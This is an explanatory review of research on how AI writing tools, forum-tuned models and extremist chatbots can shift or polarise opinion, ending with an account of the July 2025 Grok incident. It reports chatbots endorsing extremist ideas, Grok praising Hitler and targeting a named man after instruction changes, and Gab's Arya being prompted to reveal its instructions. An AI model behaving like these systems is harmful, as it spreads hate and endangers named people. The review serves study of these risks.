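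AI can also moderate opinions, at least on some subjects. *Beyond argumentation* describes two experiments with 5,000 participants in total. In one, an AI asked people to spell out the arguments for their position. Those with extreme positions on gun rules related to mental health became more moderate than people who only reflected in writing or had an AI correct their grammar. Persuasive-arguments theory might predict the opposite, since people who list reasons for their own side should become surer of it. Perhaps people notice how few reasons they have when they must produce them themselves rather than accept ready-made ones.

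### Why the results differ

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments with slanted assistants measured opinions, while Shahid and colleagues and Heseltine and colleagues mainly measured the quality of comments. A comment can become more polite and more one-sided at the same time. In both kinds of experiment, the writing moved towards what the AI supplied. Posts became one-sided because Jakesch and colleagues had instructed their assistant to argue for one side, and comments became constructive because GPT-4 had been instructed to be constructive. A forum's tool would supply the kind of writing the forum had trained it to produce.

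Timing may matter as well. The slanted assistants interrupted people as they wrote, when many may not yet have decided what to say. Shahid and colleagues required people to write at least 20 words before asking for help. Naaman told Science News that he turns to AI only after writing down his own thoughts, so that he knows where the idea came from. None of these experiments compared the same slant before and after a first draft, so the effect of timing remains a guess.

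The main limitation of these experiments is that none used a tool tuned by the participants' own community. The researchers chose the slant, and they mostly recruited strangers with mixed opinions who had no reason to care what the others thought. Members of the drivers' forum would already agree with much of what their tool wrote, which leaves less room for it to change their minds. It could still make drivers who already dislike cycle lanes dislike them more. An average shift in a mixed group doesn't show whether it would, because the shift may come mainly from people who were undecided.

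Forum members would also use their tool far more than any participant did. Six minutes with an assistant moved opinions by a fifth of a standard deviation. Daily use for a year might move them much further, or the effect might level off or fade between posts. Members would also see other people's reactions to their posts, which the writing experiments left out. If one-sided drafts earned more likes, members could learn to post more of them, as Twitter users learned to post outrage, even if the tool never changed again.

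## AI-edited posts and the opinion of a whole network

The experiments with writing assistants measured what one person wrote and believed after a few minutes. On a social network, other people read each post, and some use the same tool to reply. A slant too small to notice in any single post could build up as it passes from person to person, even if nobody retrains the tool.

Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, studied whether AI-edited posts can shift the opinion of a whole network, using editing tests, a mathematical model and an audit of a feature on X. One of their examples was LinkedIn's button for rewriting users' draft posts, which the company withdrew after more than two years.

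### Edits that change the stance

The researchers gave nine models human-written texts on 13 contested subjects. Some were Twitter posts, which the models had to improve, polish or make more engaging. Others were single sentences from the web, which the models had to turn into posts. The researchers always instructed the models to keep the user's voice and meaning. Eight of the models have public weights, and the ninth was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

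To measure whether an edit changed a post's stance, the researchers scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). They used five embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For each subject, they averaged the lists for posts that people had labelled "in favour", and separately for those labelled "against". A new text scored higher the closer its list was to the first average and the further it was from the second. The final score combined all five models, giving more weight to the more accurate ones. On the Twitter posts, this method identified the correct side 86.6% of the time overall, but 81.6% of the time on feminism.

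The main analysis excluded edits that reversed the original post's stance, because a user would be unlikely to publish them. Even among the remaining edits, the 12-billion-weight version of Google's Gemma 3 moved the Twitter posts towards "in favour" on every subject except atheism, and the other models showed broadly similar patterns. The excluded edits were often numerous, as these percentages for two of the models show.

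| Subject of the Twitter posts | Gemma 3: for to against | Gemma 3: against to for | GPT-5.6 Luna: for to against | GPT-5.6 Luna: against to for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 0.4% | 60.8% | 0.9% | 18.8% |
| Acknowledging climate change | 6.4% | 56.7% | 0.6% | 14.9% |
| Abortion | 1.7% | 16.6% | 0.9% | 5.6% |
| Hillary Clinton | 0.7% | 11.7% | 0.5% | 2.3% |
| Donald Trump | 7.9% | 7.7% | 2.7% | 3.6% |
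| Atheism | 19.3% | 1.3% | 1.5% | 3.6% |

One post asked whether the country was so desperate that it would consider a woman over 60 as president. Alibaba's Qwen3 rewrote it as praise for such a woman's resilience and wisdom, which raised the score from 0.035 to 0.985. GPT-5.6 Luna made far fewer of these reversals than Gemma, so a newer model may greatly reduce the problem. It still reversed almost a fifth of the posts against feminism.

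The scores don't measure opinion alone. One writer joked about being scared of becoming a vicar because people kept asking about it. The scorer rated the joke fairly hostile to atheism (0.231) and a slightly more devout version very hostile (0.061), although neither mentions atheists. No human raters checked the edited posts.

Some of the slant may come from edits that make posts more positive. Gemma's edits favoured both Clinton and Trump on average, which a preference for one party would not easily explain. Many of the posts labelled as against atheism are religious, so making posts more uplifting could also make them look more religious. The scorer would then record a change of tone as a change of stance. Readers might interpret it that way too, but only an experiment with readers could show that.

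Assigning a model political views can also affect its edits directly. When the researchers told Gemma that it strongly supported conservative views, its slant in favour of abortion weakened and even reversed. The models' stated opinions correlated only moderately with their edits (0.41), so asking a model for its opinions wouldn't reliably reveal its slant. For example, the models spoke well of atheism when asked, but tended to edit posts against it.

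### One sentence in Grok's instructions

X's "Explain this post" feature uses Grok to give readers background on someone else's post. X has published the instructions behind the feature, so Tsirtsis and colleagues could recreate it. They chose 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts about abortion, each from a different account, and had Grok 4.1 Fast explain each post five times, in three bullet points each time. GPT-5.4 then sorted the resulting 1,170 claims into pro-choice, pro-life and neutral.

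For pro-choice posts, 35% of the claims supported the post's side and 10% opposed it. For pro-life posts, more than half supported the post's side and 4% opposed it. The researchers estimated that a claim was 24 percentage points more likely to support a pro-life post than a pro-choice one, with a 95% credible interval of 9 to 38 points.

The researchers then removed each of X's four guidelines in turn. Only one made a clear difference to the slant: "Provide truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary, but remain objective." Including it widened the gap in support by about 20 points, and without it no statistically clear slant remained. The University of Oxford's *AI tools that can steer public opinion fall outside current regulation* (2026) attributes the slant to the words about mainstream narratives. But the sentence also contains "based", internet slang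 for being unapologetic about unfashionable opinions. Because the researchers removed the whole sentence, the test can't show which phrase was responsible.

The audit covered only one subject, using posts from 2016. GPT-5.4 sorted claims by the side they helped, not by whether they were true, so an accurate statistic could count as pro-life. Still, the guideline doesn't mention abortion or any political party, so an administrator who added a similar line to a forum's tool might not expect it to affect posts about abortion.

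### How edits could add up

To calculate what happens when many people read edited posts, Tsirtsis and colleagues adapted a model that the sociologist Noah Friedkin and the mathematician Eugene Johnsen published in 1990. Each person starts with an initial opinion between 0 and 1. In every round, they mix that initial opinion with what their neighbours in the network seem to think:

new opinion = λ × initial opinion + (1 − λ) × average of neighbours' edited opinions

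The weight λ measures stubbornness. At λ = 1, people ignore their neighbours, and at λ = 0, they keep no attachment to what they first thought. Neighbours see an opinion only after the AI has edited it. In the simplest version, the tool moves an opinion x to

mx + (1 − m)ν

where ν is the opinion that the tool pulls towards and m is the share of the original that survives. With m = 0.8 and ν = 0.9, a post at 0.6 appears to readers as 0.66. In effect, everyone gains an extra neighbour who always holds the opinion ν.

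The shift in the first round of edits is the one-off bias, which averages (1 − m) times the distance from the population's initial average to ν. Readers then adopt part of that shift, write their next posts from the new position, and the tool edits those posts too. If everyone is equally stubborn and has equal influence overall, the average opinion eventually shifts by the one-off bias multiplied by

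(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m))

With λ = 0.3 and m = 0.8, this factor is 0.7/0.44, or about 1.6. With λ = 0.5 it is about 0.83, so the final shift is smaller than the one-off bias. The network amplifies the bias only when m(1 − λ) is greater than λ. The factor is larger for gentle edits than for heavy ones, but gentle edits start with a smaller shift.

The researchers also simulated a network of about 81,000 real Twitter accounts. They replaced the simple formula with curves fitted to Gemma's actual edits and, in the main comparison, let 60% of users edit every post. On abortion, the average opinion always moved in the direction of Gemma's slant, by up to 8.9 times the one-off bias. That maximum comes from a setting that favours large shifts. In the simple formula, a factor of 8.9 requires a λ of about 0.10 or lower, whatever the tool, which means people give their neighbours' views at least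 nine times as much weight as their own initial view. Even 8.9 times the one-off bias can be a small shift if that bias is tiny.

In the simulation, users publish every edit unchanged and readers take every post at face value. The simulation also leaves out any direct effect of the tool on the writer, though the experiments with slanted assistants suggest there is one.

The underlying model has more support than most of its kind. *Countering Election Sway* (2025) repeats a judgement that it is the only opinion model tested in a consistent series of experiments with people, although Friedkin himself is one of the two people who made it. *Towards Consensus* (2022) points out a weakness that matters for hostile forums. In the model, people always move towards the opinions they see, but in reality a very different opinion may have no effect or may even strengthen their original view.

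### Two closed forums with opposite tools

Tsirtsis and colleagues studied one tool for a whole network. The same equations can also roughly model the two road forums, each with its own tool. In this example, which uses invented numbers, 0 means complete opposition to new cycle lanes and 1 means complete support. The cyclists average 0.6 and the drivers 0.4. Members read only their own forum, λ is 0.3 and m is 0.8. The cyclists' tool pulls towards 0.9 and the drivers' towards 0.1.

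After one round, the cyclists' average is

0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.642

and it settles near 0.695. The drivers' average settles near 0.305, so the gap between the forums grows from 0.20 to 0.39. Without any tools, the gap would stay at 0.20. Most of the growth happens early, because each round closes 44% of the remaining distance.

If a tenth of the influence on each member came from the other forum, the gap between the forums would settle at about 0.27 with the tools and 0.14 without them. The tools would still push the forums apart, but by much less than when the forums are closed to each other.

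These tools have fixed targets, but if a forum keeps retraining its tool, the target moves because the training data changes with members' opinions. Suppose the cyclists' tool slightly exaggerates its community's views, always pulling posts towards a point 0.1 beyond the current average. The average then settles near 0.647, compared with 0.632 if the target had stayed at its first value of 0.7. If the retrained tool copies the forum faithfully, its target equals the average, so the average doesn't move. Posts still become more alike, because each one moves a fifth of the way towards that average.

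Attachment to initial opinions is what limits the drift. With a fixed target, the final average always lies between the initial average and the target. At λ = 0.3 and m = 0.8, it stops 32% of the way there. With a moving target, the total shift is (1 − λ)(1 − m)/λ times the distance that the tool keeps ahead, so stubbornness matters far more:

| Stubbornness (λ) | Final average, target fixed at 0.7 | Final average, target always 0.1 ahead |
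|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.617 | 0.620 |
| 0.3 | 0.632 | 0.647 |
| 0.1 | 0.664 | 0.780 |

At λ = 0, the average would stop at 0.7 if the target were fixed, but would reach the end of the scale if the target moved.

This limit also assumes that the membership doesn't change. If moderate cyclists leave and people who like the forum's new tone replace them, the newcomers' initial opinions may average 0.647 instead of 0.6. With the target still 0.1 ahead, the average would next settle near 0.693. A forum could therefore keep drifting even if no member changes their mind very much.

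### When one model learns from everyone

A model trained on all users at once can have the opposite effect. *Reaching a Consensus in Predictive Loops* (Wu, Abebe and Mendler-Dünner, 2026) combined the opinion model with a platform that keeps adjusting its predictions as people's opinions change. According to ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *How predictions drive consensus* (2026), opinions became more alike even when the predictions were perfectly accurate, and consensus could emerge in networks where the usual models predict lasting disagreement. The platform connects people who have never spoken to each other, which two forums with separate tools would not do.

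Agreement can also form around an extreme or mistaken view. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that people and a language model can repeat one another's beliefs until a population settles on a false one. In their mathematical model, people estimate an unknown quantity from their own noisy measurements and an AI's answer. The AI bases its answer on their beliefs, but they treat the answer as independent evidence, so they count their own beliefs again each time they consult the AI.

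The outcome depends on the number of people multiplied by the AI's trust in each person and by each person's trust in the AI, where 1 means trusting a report as much as one's own evidence. Everyone eventually reaches the right answer if this product is 1 or less, but above 1, early errors become permanent because repeated evidence outweighs new measurements. With 100 people, trust of just over 0.1 in each direction is enough to make errors permanent. But Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to trust each contribution less as a group grows, and the permanent error could also be small. The result could apply to questions with a right answer, such as how many accidents a cycle lane prevents, but not to whether the city should value cycling.

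Qiu and colleagues then simulated the loop in text. GPT-4.1 Nano played 100 people with opinions taken from r/ChangeMyView, and an authority that summarised their opinions and reported the summary back to them. On each of four subjects, the group's opinions converged near 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale whose ends were extreme statements from the subreddit. On one subject, opinions began evenly balanced and ended around 0.9 after 200 rounds.

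These groups became more extreme without splitting into camps. Convergence was much easier than it would be among real people, because every simulated person was a copy of the same small model, following instructions about how much to trust the authority. A simulation with two authorities, each summarising only its own community, would be closer to the road forums.

Qiu and colleagues also looked for signs of the loop in real use. They measured the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI models through another website over a year. Variety declined among GPT-4 users but rose, on the main measure, among GPT-3.5 Turbo users.

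Qiu and colleagues also checked whether the trend in message variety turned downwards when the site switched to a newer version of a model. On the main measure it did at all three switches, although other measures gave mixed results for one of them. Among the most active 1% of users, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after updates, but only two results were statistically significant. The researchers say they aren't certain why the drops occurred, and users may have brought different tasks to the new versions. Less varied messages also aren't necessarily more extreme.

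### Simulated users and the design of the simulation

A forum's software also determines who sees each post. *Polarization Dynamics Under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-Based Online Social Networks* (Safarpoor Dehkordi, Nasim and colleagues, 2026) simulated this with 100 users discussing remote work. GPT-4.1 mini wrote the posts and determined how each reader's opinion changed. Some simulations added connections between similar users, while others showed posts to additional users without connecting them.

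Both kinds of recommendation increased polarisation, which the researchers define as the variance of all opinions on a scale from −1 to 1. The variance was 0.64 without recommendations and 0.05 to 0.12 higher with them. Users' average distance from neutral also rose, from 0.80 to at least 0.90. But recommendations also showed users more posts. When the researchers stopped each simulation after the same number of post views, the variance was 0.68 to 0.72, so extra exposure explained part of the increase. Showing posts to very many additional users sometimes reduced polarisation, perhaps because more of those users held opposing opinions.

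These simulated users behaved differently from those in the averaging model. Depending on the language model, they became more extreme after 18–23% of messages from someone more moderate on their own side, and after 27–40% of messages from the other side. In the averaging model, messages from the other side cannot have this effect. Real people sometimes react this way, but it is unclear whether they do so as often. The language models also had their own biases on remote work. In one test, GPT-4.1 mini's users drifted slightly in favour of it and DeepSeek's slightly against.

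Even the layout of the instructions can change a simulation's result. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, had models play a game in which two players choose whether to cooperate. Reformatting the same character description changed GPT-5.2's rate of cooperation by 76 percentage points, but another leading model's by only 1. In their simulated social network, measures of polarisation also shifted with how often like-minded users were neighbours and which users were best connected. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of the field, reports that language models reproduce the results of many experiments on people but often exaggerate the effects.

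Simulations can show that a loop could push opinions apart under stated assumptions, and which assumptions matter most. They can't show how stubborn a forum's members are, how many would publish an edit unchanged, or whether a simulated round corresponds to a day or a year. Agreement between several simulations is weak evidence if they all use similar language models to stand in for people.

### Groups of real people

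Experiments with human groups can test some of these assumptions, though so far only over short periods. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 879 people in groups of three divide real money among charities, with AI facilitators guiding some of the discussions. The facilitators didn't significantly improve agreement, but they shifted some charities' shares by up to 5.5 percentage points. Participants preferred discussions with a facilitator, and they reported more trust in the process in the same conditions where the facilitator steered the result.

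Huq, Claggett and Shirado (2025), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation*, studied whom people choose to talk to. The opinion model keeps those connections fixed. In their experiment, 711 Americans discussed a divisive subject in small chat rooms over four three-minute rounds, and could change rooms after each one. Some received GPT-4o message suggestions that firmly restated their own position, even if it was divisive. Others received suggestions that also acknowledged the other members' views, and a third group wrote without help.

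Rooms became more mixed when people received the suggestions that acknowledged others. The correlation between the opinions of people sharing a room fell by an average of 0.135, significantly more than among people writing without AI. The self-centred suggestions had no significant effect on this correlation, but the average opinions of different rooms grew further apart than without AI. Only 6.4% of participants changed their stated position at any point, so the rooms changed mainly because people moved between them.

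The experiment also supports an assumption of the Twitter simulation. Participants sent 96.3% of the suggestions they used without changing a word. However, between 18% and 26% of those offered suggestions never used any.

A separate group saw only a written reminder to acknowledge others and look for common ground, which had no detectable effect on who talked to whom. The researchers ran that group almost a year later, so this comparison is weaker than the others. If it holds, a tool can change a forum's membership in ways that asking people to be considerate does not. A tool trained to sound like the drivers' forum would probably resemble the self-centred version and give any cyclists still posting there more reason to leave.

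## What extremist groups have done with language models

There is little public evidence that extremist groups tune models on their own posts. Most known cases of extremists using AI involve the same chatbots and image generators that everyone else uses. Still, members of extremist forums seem likely to want their own models, because they already agree on much, few opponents post there, and mainstream chatbots often refuse to write what they want.

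There are three kinds of evidence, and reports often mix them. Researchers have run experiments, which show what a model could write. Companies have offered products to extremist communities, which shows that these companies expect demand. Observers have recorded what groups and individuals do with AI, and only these records show actual use.

### Two early experiments

In 2019, OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages because it was worried about misuse. To study the risks, researchers at the Middlebury Institute's Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism collected texts from four ideologies: white supremacism, jihadist Islamism, anarchism and Marxism-Leninism. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on each, then prompted each tuned model to check whether it had picked up the ideology's positions. They also ran the output through software designed to detect machine-written text.

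The tuned models could produce recognisable propaganda, and the detectors were unreliable at identifying it. The experiment was close to community tuning, except that the researchers chose the texts and no extremist group used the result. It also didn't test whether the propaganda persuaded anyone.

A year later Kris McGuffie and Alex Newhouse, from the same centre, tested GPT-3 in *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models* (2020). A few examples in the input were enough to set the ideology and style of GPT-3's output without fine-tuning. It gave largely factual answers to plain questions about the QAnon conspiracy theory, but it answered as a believer after being given examples written from a believer's point of view. It could also imitate threads from a neo-Nazi forum. These demonstrations don't show how often GPT-3 would produce such text in ordinary use or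 how the text would affect readers.

They thought that OpenAI's safeguards were strong and that the greater danger would come from unregulated copies. Models that anyone can download and alter have since become common, and safeguards have become stronger on some company-run models but not all. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) found that recent GPT and Claude models almost never agreed to argue for things like joining a terrorist group, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro agreed to almost any request in the test. So a group that wants propaganda may not need to fine-tune a model or find an unregulated copy if one large company's model will write it.

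### Forums that made their own

The best-known case of forum users altering a model themselves began in early 2023. Meta gave approved researchers access to its new language model, LLaMA, and about a week later someone posted a link to the weights on 4chan. *‘RedPilled AI’* (Siegel, 2023) describes users sharing set-up guides and, within two weeks, screenshots of altered versions making antisemitic claims. Some users also built chatbots that played crude stereotypes of black people and left-wing activists.

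Here, members of the community were observed using the models, whereas an outsider made GPT-4chan. But it is unclear whether anyone trained LLaMA on 4chan posts. Siegel says the training or weights behind the altered versions were unknown, and it is impossible to tell from a screenshot whether a model was tuned or given hostile instructions. Some of the stereotyped characters ran on Character.AI, a commercial service whose users write a character's description and have no access to the weights.

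Siegel also suggests that such models get better at producing violent material the more people use them. But use alone doesn't change a model's weights, and Siegel doesn't report that anyone fed users' reactions back into the models, so there is no evidence that the fourth link of the loop was present.

The clearest attempt by an extremist site to tune a model on its own posts came from 8kun, the successor to the message board 8chan, where the QAnon movement grew. In February 2024 WIRED reported that 8kun was training an AI on the site's content and offering it to paying subscribers. The published responses were practically incoherent. Jim Watkins, who owns the site, said that training would take about a year and would probably bring improvements.

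### Gab's chatbots

Gab, a far-right social network, launched its chatbot service in January 2024. Gilbert's WIRED article *Gab's Racist AI Chatbots Have Been Instructed to Deny the Holocaust*, which also covered 8kun, reported that the service had 91 characters, including Adolf Hitler. When prompted to reveal its instructions, the default character, Arya, listed opinions it was supposed to hold, including that accounts of the Holocaust were exaggerated, that climate change was a scam and that the 2020 US presidential election had been rigged.

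Chatbots sometimes invent instructions when asked for them, so the list alone isn't proof. But Arya's answers on the election and the climate matched it, and Gab's founder, Andrew Torba, defended the service for allowing views that dispute "mainstream narratives". Gab also had left-wing characters, including a transgender rights activist that condemned Gab for promoting hate and another that called Torba an extremist. They probably shared a model with the Hitler and Arya characters, in which case most of the difference between them must have come from their instructions.

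It is unclear whether Gab also tuned a model on its users' posts. WIRED could not determine which model the chatbots used. Blue Square Alliance Against Hate's *Gab AI* states that the model was trained on content from Gab, but later says there is no public information about how it was trained or fine-tuned. Without a statement from Gab or a technical analysis, the claim that it was trained on Gab content is a guess. Gab could also have changed the model since 2024.

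The distinction matters because the company writes the instructions. If Arya's views come only from those instructions, Gab's users could post or vote as they liked without changing its answers, and the first link of the loop would be missing. Arya would then be more like a partisan newspaper than a tool that a forum has trained to sound like its members.

Tests give clearer evidence of what Arya writes. *Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan, 2026), a report by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, compared it with nine mainstream chatbots. For antisemitism, misogyny and hatred of migrants, analysts posed as users who were curious about extremist ideas, already believed them or were thinking of acting on them. Each conversation started with two standard prompts and ran for up to ten, which gave about 180 responses per chatbot. Two analysts scored every response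 from 1 (no risk) to 5 (critical risk).

| Type of chatbot | Number tested | Average risk | Responses scoring 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream, general-purpose | 6 | 1.5 | 21 of about 1,080 (2%) |
| Mainstream, companion | 3 | 2.0 | 33 of about 540 (6%) |
| Gab's Arya | 1 | 4.2 | 162 of 180 (90%) |

Arya escalated most often with users who were merely curious, encouraging or intensifying extremist ideas in 97% of its responses to them, compared with 60% for users who already believed those ideas. Dukić and colleagues suggest that believers' messages were already so extreme that they left Arya little to add. Arya did more than agree with the user, often introducing conspiracy theories that the analyst had not mentioned.

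The analysts could write their own follow-up prompts when they noticed a harmful answer, so the conversations differed, and a chatbot that gave one early may have faced harder questions. That might affect the smaller differences in the table but could hardly explain Arya's score. Dukić and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to how each system was designed. However, their test can't separate the effects of Arya's training from those of its instructions. It also didn't measure whether the chatbots change users' opinions, because analysts played the users.

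Arya has also become easier to find. From July 2025, Gab let people on X summon it by tagging its account. Arya's app reached Apple's and Google's stores in February 2026, although both companies had banned Gab's social media app in 2017. The Antisemitism Research Center calls Arya the most prominent chatbot built to promote hatred of Jews, but still a fringe tool. In 2024 Torba said the service was gaining 100,000 users a week, but when WIRED asked for evidence, he gave none beyond his word as chief executive.

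### What monitors see groups doing

Images and videos are much more prominent than tuned language models in recent monitoring. For *The Use of AI by Extremist Actors on Social Media* (2026), the German deradicalisation organisation Violence Prevention Network looked closely at a few Instagram accounts whose pictures it presumed were made with AI. A far-right account with 24,000 followers portrayed blond families as proud and migrants as threatening. An Islamist account with just over 1,600 followers posted long animated videos of heroic protesters, and a conspiracy account with more than 410,000 used a comic-style diagram to explain its theory.

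Violence Prevention Network argues that AI lets such accounts produce professional-looking pictures quickly and cheaply, and makes a movement look bigger than it is. The second point recalls the social comparison explanation of group polarisation. Three accounts are too few to show how common the practice is. The follower counts also don't show whether the AI pictures attracted anyone, since people may have followed an account for other reasons or before it used AI.

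A broader comparison comes from VOX-Pol, a research network on online extremism, and the Christchurch Call Foundation, which grew out of the response to the 2019 attack on two mosques in New Zealand. Their report covers jihadists, the violent extreme right, violent misogynists including "incels", and networks that promote violence for its own sake. VOX-Pol (2026) announced the report in its November newsletter, and Stuart Macdonald and Allysa Czerwinsky summarise its findings on pictures and video in VOX-Pol's *Responding to AI Misuse by Violent Extremist and Nihilistic Actors* (2026).

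All four used AI to make and edit images and videos, but for different purposes. Jihadist material favoured religious symbols and scenes of prayer. It largely avoided gore, which might trigger moderation, and human faces, which Salafi doctrine forbids depicting. The extreme right made jokes, including pictures that put mass murderers in cute or banal settings, and some of these got many thousands of engagements on platforms such as TikTok. The joking tone makes violence seem trivial and the posts harder for moderators to recognise.

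In the second part of the same article, Czerwinsky and Macdonald (2026) add that AI-made extremist content often falls below moderation thresholds, which tend to be based on well-known names, slogans and direct incitement. The toxicity scores in earlier sections have the same weakness. Czerwinsky and Macdonald want developers to test their models separately for each kind of extremist, with help from specialists, and want AI companies and social media platforms to share warning signs.

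These findings concern general tools that groups have put to their own uses, as does a case reported in 404 Media's *Founder of Neo-Nazi Group the Base Instructs Followers to Use 'Uncensored' AI*. The founder pointed followers to a model that a company already offered, rather than telling them to build one. His post doesn't show how many followers took the advice. *Global Far-Right Extremist Exploitation of Artificial Intelligence and Alt-Tech*, an exploratory analysis of 12 far-right groups in Britain, the United States, Australia and New Zealand, likewise found groups exploring AI to get ahead of governments' efforts to counter extremism.

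Individuals planning violence have also used general chatbots. Tech Against Terrorism (2026), a group that tracks extremists' use of technology, counted more than 30 public cases in which AI assisted terrorism, violent extremism or mass violence. The cases involved at least 11 AI tools and were linked to more than 70 deaths. The count doesn't show how many of those deaths would have happened without AI, and it includes some killers with no ties to an extremist community. ICCT's *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI* describes a teenager arrested in Montreal in August on suspicion of planning an ideologically motivated school attack. Police allege that he may have used AI to plan it, but much about the case remains confidential.

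### Testing the chatbots people already use

If extremists and people drawn to extremism mostly use general chatbots, those chatbots' responses matter more than those of a rare tuned model. Dukić and colleagues cite a 2023 report by Britain's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, which similarly judged that mainstream models may pose a greater risk than purpose-built "terrorist chatbots" because far more people use them.

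In 2021, a man broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had talked at length with an AI "girlfriend" on Replika, a companion app with no extremist purpose. WIRED writes that the chatbot encouraged him to kill the Queen, while Dukić and colleagues say that it never explicitly advocated terrorism but validated his growing delusion.

The Christchurch Call Foundation's Elevate benchmark tests chatbots for risks that arise while someone's motivation to cause harm is still developing. In *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?*, Jankowicz (2026) interviewed Mackenzie Rice, who worked on the benchmark, about its test of 11 chatbots. Earlier safety tests had concentrated on practical help, such as planning an attack or making propaganda.

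In *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?*, Windeler and Rice describe a method in which a panel of experts reviews simulated conversations. The method has two kinds of scenario. In "exploration", the user seeks information, and the chatbot has to recognise when it should refuse or leave something out. In "expression", the user vents a grievance, and the chatbot has to avoid making it more ideological. At a minimum, a chatbot should never endorse or introduce extremist ideas.

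A chatbot fails a scenario if most of the judges fail it. Rice says the team didn't require unanimity because people disagree about where harm begins this early on. A conversation that three of five judges fail counts the same as one that all five fail, so a chatbot with many narrow failures could get the same score as one with many flagrant failures. The split between judges would be worth publishing alongside the score.

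In the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's test, the average risk score of the mainstream chatbots rose from 1.6 in the first response to 2.1 in the tenth. Claude's score did not rise, and the score of Grok, which had posted antisemitic replies on X in July 2025, rose by only 0.1. One companion app rejected extremist claims at the start of some conversations and had adopted them by the end. These shifts happened within single conversations, without any change to the models' weights.

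### From more text to more recruits

Many warnings about extremists and AI assume that cheaper propaganda means more recruits. That requires two further steps, and neither is automatic.

First, someone has to read the extra text. Suppose a forum's members open posts 10,000 times a day in total, and a tool raises the number of new posts from 500 to 5,000 a day. Unless members spend more time there, the average post will go from 20 readers to two. Extra posts can help more on a large platform, because the recommendation system could pick up any of them. If one post in a thousand spreads widely, ten times as many posts could produce ten times as many that spread, provided they are as good as the old ones and moderators don't remove them.

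Blue Square Alliance Against Hate counted more than 56,000 replies by Arya in its first weeks on X, with over 9 million impressions, or about 160 per reply. An impression is one appearance on a screen, so a person who scrolled past ten replies would count ten times. Users had to tag Arya to get a reply, so many of those who saw one may have been looking for it. The figures may also be unreliable, because the same page lists 45 trillion impressions for 44 million posts tagging Grok, an implausible million per post.

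Second, readers have to become recruits. The people who see an extremist post include opponents, journalists and users who forget it within seconds. Dukić and colleagues cite earlier work by their institute that found one-to-one contact matters more for radicalisation than broad exposure to violent extremist content. If so, flooding a platform with machine-written posts may win few recruits. A chatbot that holds thousands of private conversations at once is more worrying, because it offers one-to-one contact without taking up a recruiter's time. But Dukić and colleagues acknowledge that little data connects such conversations to what people later do.

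Small effects could still matter, because one additional attacker can kill many people, but they are very hard to detect. If a chatbot turned one user in a million towards violence, a study of 10,000 users would almost certainly miss it. A list of known attackers who used chatbots would not reveal it either, because so many people now use chatbots that some attackers would have used them anyway. Researchers could more easily measure earlier steps, such as whether people who talk to Arya join extremist groups more often than similar people who don't, although people who seek Arya out probably already differ from those who don't.

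## Grok on X in July 2025: users' posts, extremist replies and named targets

Unlike Gab's Arya, which was built for people who largely share Gab's views, Grok answered anyone who tagged it in a thread on X. Elon Musk's xAI makes Grok and owns X. On 8 July 2025, Grok posted praise of Hitler, antisemitic remarks and violent fantasies about a man in Minnesota. xAI said faulty instructions had made Grok echo users' posts. If so, a community's posts can make a deployed model far more extreme within hours, without any further training.

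### From the announcement to the apology

Musk had promised for weeks to overhaul Grok, which he accused of "parroting legacy media". On 21 June he asked X users for statements that were "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true", to use in training. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, found falsehoods among users' replies, such as a claim that second-hand smoke isn't real. On 4 July Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". That weekend, the company changed Grok's published instructions, telling it to assume that media viewpoints are biased and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. By the morning of 8 July, users were complaining of a rightward tilt, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt*.

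Grok's replies became much more extreme later that day. A troll account with a Jewish surname had insulted children who died in a flood in Texas. When a user asked Grok to identify the person in a screenshot, it named the account and added an antisemitic remark about the surname. When asked which historical figure could best deal with such people, it recommended Hitler, and in a later reply it described measures from the Holocaust with approval. It also called itself "MechaHitler".

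xAI switched the bot off at about 3:13 p.m. Pacific time and deleted many of the posts. For a while Grok could reply only with images, according to PinkNews' *Musk’s AI firm forced to delete chatbot posts* (2025), though people could still use it in private chats. Musk wrote the next day that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", and xAI released a new model, Grok 4, as planned. On the night of 11 July xAI apologised for the bot's "horrific behavior" and soon turned its account back on.

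### xAI's explanation

Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's statement. At about 11 p.m. on 7 July, xAI updated "an upstream code path", meaning software that prepares the model's input. The update mistakenly added a set of old instructions to that input and was active for 16 hours, roughly until xAI switched the bot off. According to xAI, the update left the bot "susceptible to existing X user posts", even extremist ones, and the underlying language model was not the cause.

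xAI blamed three of the added lines. These instructed Grok to be blunt and not fear offending people who are politically correct; to reflect the tone, context and language of the post it was answering; and to reply "just like a human" and keep things engaging. xAI wrote that the lines led Grok to prioritise earlier posts in a thread and reinforce whatever leanings users had already brought out, including hate speech. The company said it had run experiments to identify these lines, but its statement does not include the results.

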